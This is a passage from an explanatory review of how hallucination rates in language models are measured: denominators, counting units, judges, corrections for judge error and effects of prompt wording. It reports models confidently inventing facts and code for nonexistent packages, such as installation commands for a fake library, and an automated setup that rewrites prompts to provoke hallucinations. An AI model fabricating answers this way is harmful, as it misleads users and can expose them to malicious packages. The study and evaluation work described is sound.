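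Training can produce this kind of caution without adding much knowledge. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* lists results for two earlier Liquid models. Accuracy rose only from 7.33% in the older model to 8.67% in the newer one, while the hallucination rate fell from about 93% to 37%. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 86% to 33%. According to *Liquid AI Releases LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (2026), one stage of the newer model's reinforcement learning aimed to make it abstain on questions beyond its reliable knowledge. These results suggest that developers can change the hallucination rate a lot when they try to. The comparison doesn't establish that rewards for guessing make models guess, because it wasn't a controlled experiment and Liquid AI also added reasoning and more pretraining.

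Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On 100 questions, Fable gives about 21 more right answers than Carbon at its high setting, and about seven more wrong ones. Carbon is better only if a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable is the better choice for people who check every answer anyway, but those who act on answers without checking them, and can easily look up whatever the model declines to answer, may well prefer Carbon.

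Artificial Analysis (2026) balances accuracy and hallucination differently again in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and non-hallucination 5%. Fable would earn about 10.0 of these 15 points and Carbon at its high setting about 10.3, which is roughly a tie given the rounding, although Fable leads by 13 points on the net score. A model that abstained on every question would earn all 5 points for non-hallucination.

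### Should errors be a share of non-correct responses?

The main argument for this denominator is that it separates a model's accuracy from its tendency to guess when it can't answer correctly. If a model is replaced by a larger one and accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, with neither model ever abstaining, wrong answers fall from 60% of questions to 20%. The hallucination rate stays at 100%, because both models still guess every time. The fall in wrong answers comes from greater accuracy, but on its own it could be mistaken for a sign that the developer had trained the model to be more honest. Among real models, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

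Guessing is also worth measuring separately for practical reasons, because a model that recognises the limits of its knowledge can search the web or pass the question to a person. Jackson and colleagues suggest that Claude 4.5 Haiku would suit such uses, because its hallucination rate was only 26% despite an accuracy of 16%. Without a search tool, it would be a poor source on these topics, since over half of the answers it gave were wrong. In their launch article, Jackson and colleagues argue that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail is often useful in programming. Their reasoning supports penalising wrong answers to factual questions, but not necessarily in every kind of task.

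The main argument against this formula is that the rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it still makes 10 errors, but its rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and one incorrectly has a rate of 100%.

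A second problem is that the rate compares models on different questions. Fable's denominator contains the 21% of questions that it didn't answer correctly, most of which are presumably very hard, while LFM3's contains about 93% of all the questions. The tendency to guess may well vary with difficulty, because a model with some relevant knowledge can more easily produce a plausible wrong answer. An evaluator could reduce this problem by comparing two models only on questions that neither answers correctly. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models by knowledge and reliability may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

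On balance, the share of non-correct responses that are errors is worth reporting, though "hallucination rate" is a misleading name for it and it is hard to interpret without the accuracy. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the share of given answers that are wrong. Someone estimating how many false statements a service will produce needs the share of all questions answered wrongly, which also reflects how often the model answers. The net score is useful for ranking models if the penalty roughly matches the harm an error would do in the intended use. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) makes the related argument that researchers should separately measure correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered.

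### Answers, claims and tokens

AA-Omniscience asks for one fact at a time, so a wrong answer and a false claim are the same thing. In longer answers they aren't, and the length of the answer then affects the rate. Under the definition of Liu and colleagues, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. If each claim has a probability r of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one falsehood in an answer with n claims is:

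1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, the probability that an answer with 30 claims contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. An evaluator would report a hallucination rate of 2% when counting false claims, but 45% when counting answers that contain any.

| Claims in the answer | Chance of a falsehood if 0.5% of claims are false | Chance of a falsehood if 2% of claims are false |
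|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 30 | 14% | 45% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% |

Writing long answers that are entirely true is therefore very hard. A model that makes 30 claims per answer could get only about one claim in 600 wrong for 95% of its answers to be entirely true.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. Huang points out that once a model has introduced the wrong entity, correcting what follows may just produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person. Every later claim about that person's career could then be false too. In 1,000 answers with 30 claims each, a 2% error rate means 600 false claims. If each is in a different answer, 60% of answers contain a hallucination, but if they fill 20 answers completely, only 2% do. The 45% figure assumes independence, and converting the share of false claims into the share of answers with a hallucination requires knowing how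 the errors cluster.

The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model writes answers of 10 claims with 3% of them false, and another writes answers of 40 claims with 1.5% of them false. The second model has half the first's error rate per claim, but, again assuming independence, 45% of its answers contain a false claim, compared with 26% of the first's. The second model also makes about four times as many true claims per answer, which neither rate measures.

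Leaving a claim out of a long answer is much like abstaining on a short question. A model can lower its hallucination rate per answer by writing less, and its rate per claim by keeping only the safest claims. Huang describes conformal factuality, a technique that scores the claims in a draft and makes the text less specific to meet a chosen standard of reliability. He notes that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee an informative answer. For example, a biography could meet it by saying only that its subject was born, worked and died.

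Some benchmarks mix units. HalluHard, for example, counts whole responses for programming and individual claims for everything else. If 5% of the functions a model calls are invented and each program calls 10 functions, about 40% of its programs will contain an invented function. Longer programs would therefore raise the programming part of the average even if the model were no more likely to invent any particular function. Longer legal answers would not automatically raise the rate, because their claims are counted individually.

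Studies that count false claims can still calculate the overall rate in two ways. Suppose one answer contains two claims and another contains 38, and each has one false claim. Pooling all the claims gives 2/40, or 5%. Averaging the two answers' own rates, 50% and 2.6%, gives 26%. Pooling gives more weight to long answers, while averaging gives every answer equal weight. Either can be reasonable, but researchers have to specify which they use.

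A rate per token is the number of tokens that a judge or detector marks as hallucinated, divided by the total number in the text. If an answer of 600 tokens contains 30 claims and one gives a wrong date, the rate per claim is 3.3%. If the detector marks only the date, which might take up three tokens, the rate per token is 0.5%. If it marks the whole 20-token sentence, the rate is 3.3%. Adding another 600 tokens of greetings and repetition would halve either token rate without making the answer more accurate. Languages also need different numbers of tokens to express the same thing, which complicates comparisons between them.

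Each unit suits a different use. A lawyer who wants to file a document without editing it needs the rate per answer, measured on documents of the length they file. For an editor who checks every claim, the rate per claim is a better guide to how many corrections to expect. The rate per token is most useful to people who build software that highlights doubtful passages, because it reflects how much of the text would be marked.

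## How the judge changes the rate

Two judges can find very different numbers of hallucinations in the same text. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge the same answers from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. One judge flagged 3.5% of the answers as hallucinated and another flagged 39%. No dental expert has graded the answers, so nobody knows which judge was closest to the true rate.

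### Word overlap and model judges

The simplest judges are formulas such as ROUGE, a family that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for grading summaries. One of them, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that an answer and its stored reference contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the answer has n and the reference has m, then:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m)

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. Studies often count any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

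*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how this goes wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". The reply has 12 words and shares one with the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. Asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* has, a model replies "23 episodes", and the reference is "24 episodes". This wrong answer scores 2/4, or 0.5, and passes. With a one-word reference, every reply of six words or more fails, even if it is correct.

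A language model can instead read the question, the reference and the answer, and judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* compares the two approaches on about 11,600 questions from three standard sets. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered from memory. The paper scores each answer with both ROUGE-L and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and counts refusals as hallucinations.

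Three volunteers also labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. The counts in the last column of this table follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers flagged, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, below 0.3 | 40.1% | 95.7% | 167 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.6% | 95.7% | 91 |
| Volunteers | – | – | 70 |

The hallucination rate for these 200 answers is therefore 35% according to people, 46% according to the model judge and 84% according to ROUGE. Both automatic judges caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations. But ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 24. (The paper's text describes ROUGE at one point as precise but likely to miss hallucinations, which is the opposite of what its figures show.)

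The researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, though the two agreed on at least 64 of the 200, which both flagged as hallucinations. The 40% precision therefore exaggerates how badly ROUGE does on a typical set of answers. ROUGE's precision for Mistral averaged 63% over the three full question sets, with GPT-4o-mini's labels as the standard. The choice of judge still has a large effect on the rate. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, Mistral's hallucination rate was 92% by ROUGE and 61% by GPT-4o-mini.

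The choice of judge also affects research on methods that try to detect hallucinations without a reference answer. One such method uses perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's words were under the model that wrote it. Researchers rate these methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. For Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity scored 0.852 with labels from ROUGE and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the new score. Relative to the old score, the drop is 31%. Another method, Eigenscore, fell from 0.873 to 0.669. Some methods improved instead. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, rose from 0.769 to 0.832 for Llama on trivia questions.

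Answer length probably explains much of the drop. ROUGE tends to mark long answers as wrong, so any signal that tracks length will seem to detect hallucinations. Ranking Mistral's NQ-Open answers by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE's labels, higher than any of the six detection methods tested, but only 0.634 with GPT-4o-mini's labels.

### Judges that search the web

Long answers to open questions usually have no reference answer, so a judge has to find evidence for each claim. The usual tool is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which was released with the LongFact benchmark. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims. For each claim, it writes five Google queries, reading the snippets from each search before writing the next query, and then decides whether the snippets support the claim.

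The judge that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard also opens the sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF in each round of searching. It keeps the roughly 1,500 words most relevant to the claim, and counts the claim as a hallucination unless the source exists as cited and fully supports it. If there isn't enough evidence to decide, a model with its own web search judges the claim instead.

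To test this judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking the roughly 120 claims in ten answers to research questions.

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
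| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The gap between 87.9% and 81.8% is only six or seven claims, all from ten answers in one domain, so it is weak evidence that HalluHard's judge is better. Judging by the percentages, the comparison with the automatic judges seems to have covered only the 100 or so claims on which the students agreed. If so, it left out the most debatable claims, and the 87.9% isn't directly comparable with the 92.5%.

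The individual errors are better evidence for reading full texts. In about half the cases where SAFE was wrong about the content and HalluHard's judge was right, SAFE had too little context. For example, it rejected a correct claim about a physics review because the snippets described only the review's general topic. Most of the other disagreements were about strictness, which the two students also disagreed on. HalluHard's judge, for instance, rejected one real article because the citation gave its last page as 644 instead of 645.

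Fan and colleagues also asked one annotator to check the judge's verdicts on 100 legal claims. The annotator agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content, though reviewing the judge's verdicts instead of assessing the claims independently may have raised the agreement. In one case, the judge had accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that, according to the annotator, went beyond the court's opinion, so the judge makes errors in both directions.

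More searching doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compares SAFE with the majority verdict of three people with full internet access. SAFE's verdicts matched theirs on 84.5% of claims, and it took about 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer. The paper's own method, which searches only once per claim, matched on 89.3%. The researchers suspect that SAFE's five searches return many duplicates and irrelevant results that mislead the model.

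A judge that searches the web also needs a rule for claims it finds nothing about. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, argue that failing to find a source in an open search doesn't show that a claim is false, and they would label such claims "unknown". HalluHard's judge once rejected a citation to a real appeals court case because its searches couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. Evidence on obscure subjects is harder to find, so such errors could inflate hallucination rates most on the questions models already answer worst.

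### Disagreement between people

Human annotators, whose verdicts researchers usually treat as the standard, can disagree even about a simple question. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, gave three people 93 responses to prompts about invented things, such as a 2017 Geneva Protocol that legalised predictive sentencing. The annotators knew that each thing was invented and only had to decide whether the response treated it as real. The share of responses judged to do so ranged from 6.5% to 19.4% depending on the annotator, and was 10.8% by majority verdict.

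The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.667. Much of the disagreement came from one annotator's use of a middle category for responses that discuss the topic but not the invented thing itself. By majority vote, 29% of the responses were in this category, so the rule for counting them could change the reported rate by up to 29 percentage points.

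### Scores and thresholds

Many model judges give a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers then have to choose a cut-off. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, had one language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt to draw worse hallucinations from another. A judge scored each response from 0 (no hallucination) to 100. Over 1,000 runs, the success rate depended on how much the score had to rise:

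| Definition of success | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Any increase | 81.6% |
| At least 10 points | 77.6% |
| At least 20 points | 70.8% |

Lee and colleagues report their main results in three bands instead: no hallucination, weak and strong. They fitted the cut-offs separately to each judge's scores, so a score of 70 counts as weak from Llama 3.1 8B but strong from OpenAI's o3. With Llama as judge, about 76% of the 1,000 final responses were strong hallucinations. When the researchers had a model check the factual claims in the same responses, it found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of the responses and judged 35% of all claims unsupported. The two methods measure somewhat different things, since half of the runs aimed to produce faulty reasoning rather than unsupported additions.

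Replacing the Llama judge with Qwen2.5-7B lowered the success rate from 71.4% to 46.0% in runs that aimed for unsupported additions. However, the judge's feedback also guides how the prompts are rewritten, so the two judges weren't scoring the same responses. The drop therefore reflects differences in both the scoring and the prompts.

### False positives when hallucinations are rare

Suppose a share θ of claims are truly hallucinated. The judge flags a share q₁ of these (its recall, also called sensitivity) and passes a share q₀ of the sound claims (its specificity). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the rate that the judge will report:

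p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the hallucinations the judge catches, and the second is the sound claims it flags by mistake. The table is calculated for a fairly good judge, which catches 90% of hallucinations and passes 95% of sound claims.

| True rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 4.95% | 5.85% | 15% |
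| 5% | 4.5% | 4.75% | 9.25% | 49% |
| 20% | 18% | 4% | 22% | 82% |
| 60% | 54% | 2% | 56% | 96% |

When the true rate is 1%, the reported rate is almost six times too high, and most of the flagged claims are not hallucinations. When the true rate is 60%, the reported rate is slightly too low. Halving the true rate from 2% to 1% would lower the reported rate only from 6.7% to 5.85%. The same judge can therefore be good enough for a hard benchmark but nearly useless for an easy one.

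Solving the formula for θ gives a correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends making this correction with judge error rates estimated from a sample whose true labels are known. The correction turns the reported 5.85% back into 1%, but it requires very accurate estimates when hallucinations are rare. If the estimated specificity is 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is −0.2%, and if it is 96%, the corrected rate is 2.2%. Even an estimate of specificity from 500 sound claims has a standard error of about one percentage point.

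*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out two more limits of the correction. It becomes unstable for weak judges because its denominator is close to zero. Using one set of error rates for several models also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

### Size and direction of differences

Gosmar and Dahl suggest that the direction of a change reflects the responses themselves, while its size depends on the judge. If this were true in general, readers could trust a ranking of models even if they couldn't trust the rates. The formula supports it under one condition. If the judge has the same error rates for models A and B, then:

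p_A − p_B = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)(θ_A − θ_B)

The reported difference is smaller than the true one, but it has the same sign as long as the judge is better than chance. With the error rates in the table above, the reported difference is 85% of the true one.

A judge can reverse the ranking of two models if its error rates differ between them. Suppose that 2% of model A's claims and 1% of model B's are hallucinated, and the judge catches 90% of the hallucinated claims from each. It also wrongly flags 2% of A's sound claims and 6% of B's, perhaps because B's style is more technical. The reported hallucination rates are then 3.8% for A and 6.8% for B.

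Some studies fit the suggestion fairly well. DeShong and colleagues compared two models using five judges, and the same model had the lower hallucination rate under all five, although the gap was large enough to rule out zero under only one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) used two model judges on the same answers. For long answers from Mistral 7B, the two judges gave the same label only 72% of the time. Yet they ranked methods for predicting hallucinations almost identically, with correlations between 0.906 and 0.995 over nine comparisons.

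Random errors in individual verdicts can also cancel out in a total. In a test of preferences rather than hallucination, Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, asked GPT-4.1 which of two answers was better on each of 500 prompts, then asked again with the same setup. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point.

However, some of Gosmar and Dahl's own results change direction. They ran 310 prompts through a chain of three AI agents. The first wrote a confident draft without disclaimers, and the other two revised it to remove or soften unsupported claims. The main improvement was in the Explicit Contextualization Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how clearly a response addresses whether the thing in the prompt is real or established. A response that treats it as established scores 0, a passing or hedged remark about its status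 scores 0.5, and a direct statement, for instance that it doesn't exist, scores 1. The score is not a hallucination rate, and higher is better.

The original judge was a version of Llama 3.1, the same model that wrote the responses. Gosmar and Dahl later re-scored them with judges from other model families. The table gives the average change in score from the first draft to the final response.

| Judge | 93 prompts about invented things | 217 realistic prompts |
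|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original | +0.378 | +0.128 |
| Gemma 4 | +0.274 | −0.111 |
| Qwen 3 | +0.200 | −0.082 |

On prompts about invented things, results improved under all three judges, though the largest improvement was almost twice the smallest. On realistic prompts, such as a request to explain the current consensus on reproducibility in science, results improved under the original judge but got worse under the other two. The human annotators labelled only responses about invented things, so their labels can't directly show which judge was right about the realistic prompts. On the labelled responses, Gemma and Qwen matched the human labels better than the original judge did. The original judge gave an average of 0.74 to responses that contained no statements about the invented thing, compared with 0.18 from Gemma and 0.07 from Qwen.

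The new judges also followed a different procedure. The original judge saw all three stages of a response together, with labels, and its instructions stated whether a high or low score was better. The new judges saw one unlabelled response at a time and used rewritten definitions. When the original Llama model scored the responses under the new procedure, the average change over all 310 prompts was −0.028 instead of +0.203, so changing the procedure alone was enough to reverse the overall result.

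Two of the study's other measures, the density of factual claims and the frequency of references to evidence, did fall under all four judging setups. The fall in density ranged from 0.006 to 0.181, a thirtyfold difference. The frequency of disclaimers rose under two setups and fell under the other two.

Switching from ROUGE to a model judge can also reverse a comparison. The table gives hallucination rates on NQ-Open, including refusals, calculated from the accuracies in *The Illusion of Progress*. Prompts contained either five examples of short answers or none.

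| Model and prompt | ROUGE | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 75.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama, five examples | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral, no examples | 92.2% | 61.0% |
| Mistral, five examples | 79.1% | 64.2% |

With five examples in the prompt, Llama hallucinates less than Mistral according to ROUGE but more according to GPT-4o-mini. Across the three question sets and two models, the examples lowered the hallucination rate in all six cases when measured by ROUGE, but raised it in five of the six when measured by GPT-4o-mini. A likely reason is that the examples encouraged short answers, which score better on ROUGE. They also made Llama refuse 692 NQ-Open questions instead of 139.

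A judge can also produce a difference by counting the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip and one of them had the wrong destination. The judge flagged any mention of a wrong value. If a planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge counted a hallucination, even though the planner had caught the mistake. When the agents could read each other's messages, the average share of facts that an output contradicted, as scored by the judge, rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which made the error appear to be spreading.

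Rodrigues then had judges from three companies label whether each output asserted the wrong value or attributed it to someone else. When agents shared messages, the rate rose by 0.200 if every mention counted, but changed by −0.021, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, if only the output's own assertions counted. The sharing condition had only ten trials, nobody has yet checked the labels by hand, and a few later tests with other judges or prompts found small increases. Still, Rodrigues has withdrawn an earlier claim that sharing messages spread the error. All three new judges reproduced most of the original increase when they counted mentions, so a more accurate judge with the same instructions would not have fixed the problem.

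## How the wording of a request changes the rate

A model may answer a request correctly but give a false answer when the same request is worded differently. Some researchers study this by searching large collections of questions for features that are more common in those that models get wrong. Others reword questions and compare the answers. The first approach can cover hundreds of thousands of questions, but questions that differ in wording usually differ in content as well.

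### Features of questions that draw false answers

*What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026), from the bank J.P. Morgan, is the largest study of existing questions. It analysed 369,837 questions from 13 standard sets but tested only one model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote paraphrases of each question, and the researchers kept six that stayed close to the original meaning. GPT-4o then answered all six. A question counts as "safe" if none of the six answers is a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three are, and "risky" if four or more are.

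GPT-4o also labelled each original question for 17 linguistic features, such as negation, rare words and pronouns with nothing to refer to. A parser, which is a program that analyses grammar, added numerical measures such as the number of clauses. Watson and colleagues then fitted an ordinal model, a standard tool for outcomes that fall into ordered categories. If Y is 0 for a safe question, 1 for a borderline one and 2 for a risky one, then:

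log [Pr(Y > k) / Pr(Y ≤ k)] = η − τₖ

Here k is 0 or 1, τₖ is a cut-off estimated from the data, and η is the sum of the coefficients of all the features a question has. A feature with coefficient β therefore multiplies the odds of a riskier category by e^β, which is its odds ratio. The coefficient for lack of specificity is 0.868, so its odds ratio is 2.38. If a question would otherwise have a 25% chance of being risky, or odds of 1 to 3, lack of specificity raises the odds to 2.38 to 3 and the chance to 44%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other features.

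| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of "risky", if otherwise 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 44% |
| Clause complexity, labelled by GPT-4o | 1.76 | 37% |
| Negation | 1.36 | 31% |
| Unresolved pronouns | 1.24 | 29% |
| Rare words | 1.10 | 27% |
| Dependency depth, from the parser | 0.88 | 23% |
| Number of clauses, from the parser | 0.77 | 20% |
| Answerability | 0.33 | 10% |

"Tell me about Tesla" lacks specificity because it could refer to the company, its cars or its shares. "Is there life on Europa?" is not answerable because nobody knows. The odds ratios for the two parser measures apply to one unit on a rescaled measure, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with those of the other odds ratios.

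Questions that GPT-4o labels as complex because they have several subordinate clauses carry a higher risk of hallucination. Yet questions in which the parser counts more clauses, or finds more layers of grammatical dependence, carry a lower risk. The simple correlations with risk also have opposite signs, so the conflict doesn't come from putting overlapping measures into one model. Watson and colleagues suggest that extra structure can provide helpful context.

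Differences between tasks may explain this better. Only 8% of questions that come with a passage containing the answer are risky, compared with 23% of multiple-choice questions and 45% of open questions with no passage. Watson and colleagues say their measure of length covers both the question and its context. If their clause counts do too, a high count may mostly indicate that GPT-4o was given a passage containing the answer. The odds ratios in the table come from a version of the model that doesn't adjust for the task or the question set, so they can be misleading. For example, the odds ratio for length is 0.81, which makes longer questions seem safer, but among open questions with no passage, the risky share rises with length.

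The verdict of a model judge also decides every hallucination label, although the scoring formula includes two other measures. Each answer gets a score of 0.6J + 0.3F + 0.1B, where J is the judge's verdict (0 or 1) and F and B are measures of textual similarity between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The score is at least 0.6 if J is 1 and at most 0.4 if J is 0, so the similarity measures never change a label. Watson and colleagues chose the weights using 100 answers labelled by people, but any weight above one half for the judge would have produced the same labels. Relying on the judge alone could matter most for vague questions. If a question has several reasonable readings and the judge has one stored answer, it may reject a correct answer to another reading.

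To better isolate the effect of each feature, Watson and colleagues estimated how likely each question was to have that feature, based on its other features and its source. They then reweighted the questions so that those with and without the feature were otherwise similar. After this adjustment, vague questions were still 21 percentage points more likely to be risky, and questions labelled as complex were 10 points more likely. A second method gave estimates of 20 and 8 points.

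Watson and colleagues report no such estimate for answerability or negation, because too few questions with and without these features were comparable. About 93% of the questions are answerable. They call answerability only a correlate of risk, and note that one can't make an unanswerable question answerable without changing its meaning. For vagueness, the adjustment covers only what they measured, and their 17 features do not include how often a fact appears in the training text, which should matter according to Kalai and colleagues' theory. Watson and colleagues recommend adding details such as a time or place to vague questions, but they did not rewrite any questions to test whether this helps.

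### Requests for things that don't exist

Programming requests allow tighter control because researchers can make them impossible to satisfy. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 such requests for *Refusing the Impossible*. Some require something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others refer to a software package that doesn't exist. The correct response is usually to point out the problem. A model that does so but writes the requested code anyway still counts as hallucinating.

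Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters. Across all models, 54% of responses to the unsatisfiable requests were hallucinations, 31% were refusals and 15% were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled name. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. On 91 similar requests that the models could satisfy, only one of 1,547 responses was a wrongful refusal.

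In one request, a user on a deadline needs to load some settings with dotenv-vault-lite, a package that doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models tested invented something in response. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent.

Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with those that look ordinary. Models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but fabricated code for a plausible invented package 94% of the time. The contrast is real but somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The 94% applies only to npm, the main JavaScript package registry. The rate was 63% for invented Python modules and 33% for invented Java functions. A misspelled name is also easier to handle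 well, because the model can use the real package, which the judge counts as correct.

Each request also had one of ten frames, such as a casual question or a task from a boss. The table gives the hallucination rates for six of them.

| Frame | Requests | Hallucination rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% | 52–76% |
| Work on modernising a service | 26 | 63% | 51–75% |
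| Request from a tech lead | 29 | 56% | 47–65% |
| Deadline | 24 | 52% | 42–62% |
| Casual question | 30 | 44% | 33–54% |
| Someone learning the language | 32 | 43% | 32–53% |

The rate for the documentation frame was 21 points higher (95% interval: 8 to 34) than for the two question-like frames, which had the lowest rates. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to comply when the work sounds as if someone has already approved it.

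However, each request had only one frame, so this compares 23 requests with 62 different ones. Requests also varied greatly in how hard they were to resist: ten fooled none of the 17 models, while 33 fooled at least 16. A computer assigned the frames more or less at random, but with such small groups the documentation frame could easily have received more of the difficult requests. The wide interval allows for this, and the order of the frames stayed the same when Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request. But comparing the highest of ten rates with the two lowest also tends to exaggerate the difference. The true effect is probably in the same direction but may well be smaller than 21 points. Putting every request in all ten frames would give a much better estimate.

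Across all the responses, differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. The 34% includes the effects of what the requests asked for as well as how they were worded. The choice of requests can therefore affect a benchmark's result more than the choice of model, at least for models as varied as these.

### Different instructions for the same question

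A cleaner test keeps the question the same and changes only the words around it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) did this with facts that a model had already shown it could recall. Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, each answered every question six times. A fact counted as known only if all six of a model's answers exactly matched the dataset's answer. About two thirds of the answers in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, met this standard, as did about a third of those in Natural Questions, whose questions come from Google searches.

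The researchers then asked the known questions again with new instructions. The "truthful" instructions are requests for accurate answers, and the "realistic" ones resemble what ordinary users and developers write. Others are written in a hesitant or informal voice. Some are full of typing errors and contain a story about a weak student named Bob who only has to pass a test. The table gives the range of error rates across the three models, each as a share of that model's known questions.

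| Instructions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Bob's test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

Even a request for accuracy could turn a correct answer into a false one. Llama had answered that the national animal of Greenland is the polar bear, but when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it said the Arctic fox. The four kinds of instructions also led a model to get different facts wrong. For any two kinds, only 29% to 47% of all the errors that either produced occurred under both. Two models given the same instructions also made few of the same errors on facts that both knew.

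These errors can't come from missing knowledge, so the theory about rare facts doesn't cover them. But they are fairly few. With the realistic instructions, Llama got about 3% of the questions in each set wrong despite knowing the answer. It never gave the right answer to 31% of the TriviaQA questions and 64% of the Natural Questions. The new prompts contained one worked example instead of three, so the instructions may not have caused every change. Exact matching can also reject a correct answer, although Simhi and colleagues found only one such case among the 40 errors they checked.

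Instructions to be brief seem to have a larger effect on some models. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish on questions drawn partly from satirical websites and misleading forum posts. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the elections. One model answered Italy and described a nonexistent secret agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister.

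Le Jeune and colleagues varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. Some versions were neutral and others asked for a short answer, with several wordings of each. Asking for a short answer made a statistically significant difference for 11 of the 17 models and lowered performance by up to 20%. The researchers don't specify whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original score.

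*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), a blog post about the results, argues that models need space to refute a false premise. An answer of a few words leaves room to name a country, but not to explain that the plan is fictional. This is plausible but untested. A model can also reject the premise briefly, with "No country does", and brevity had no significant effect on six of the models. A model judge might also score a very short correction lower than a full one. Dora and his co-authors work for Giskard, a company that sells tools for testing language models and so benefits if customers worry about hallucination. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public investment bank Bpifrance supported the project, and Giskard has published the code and part of the data.

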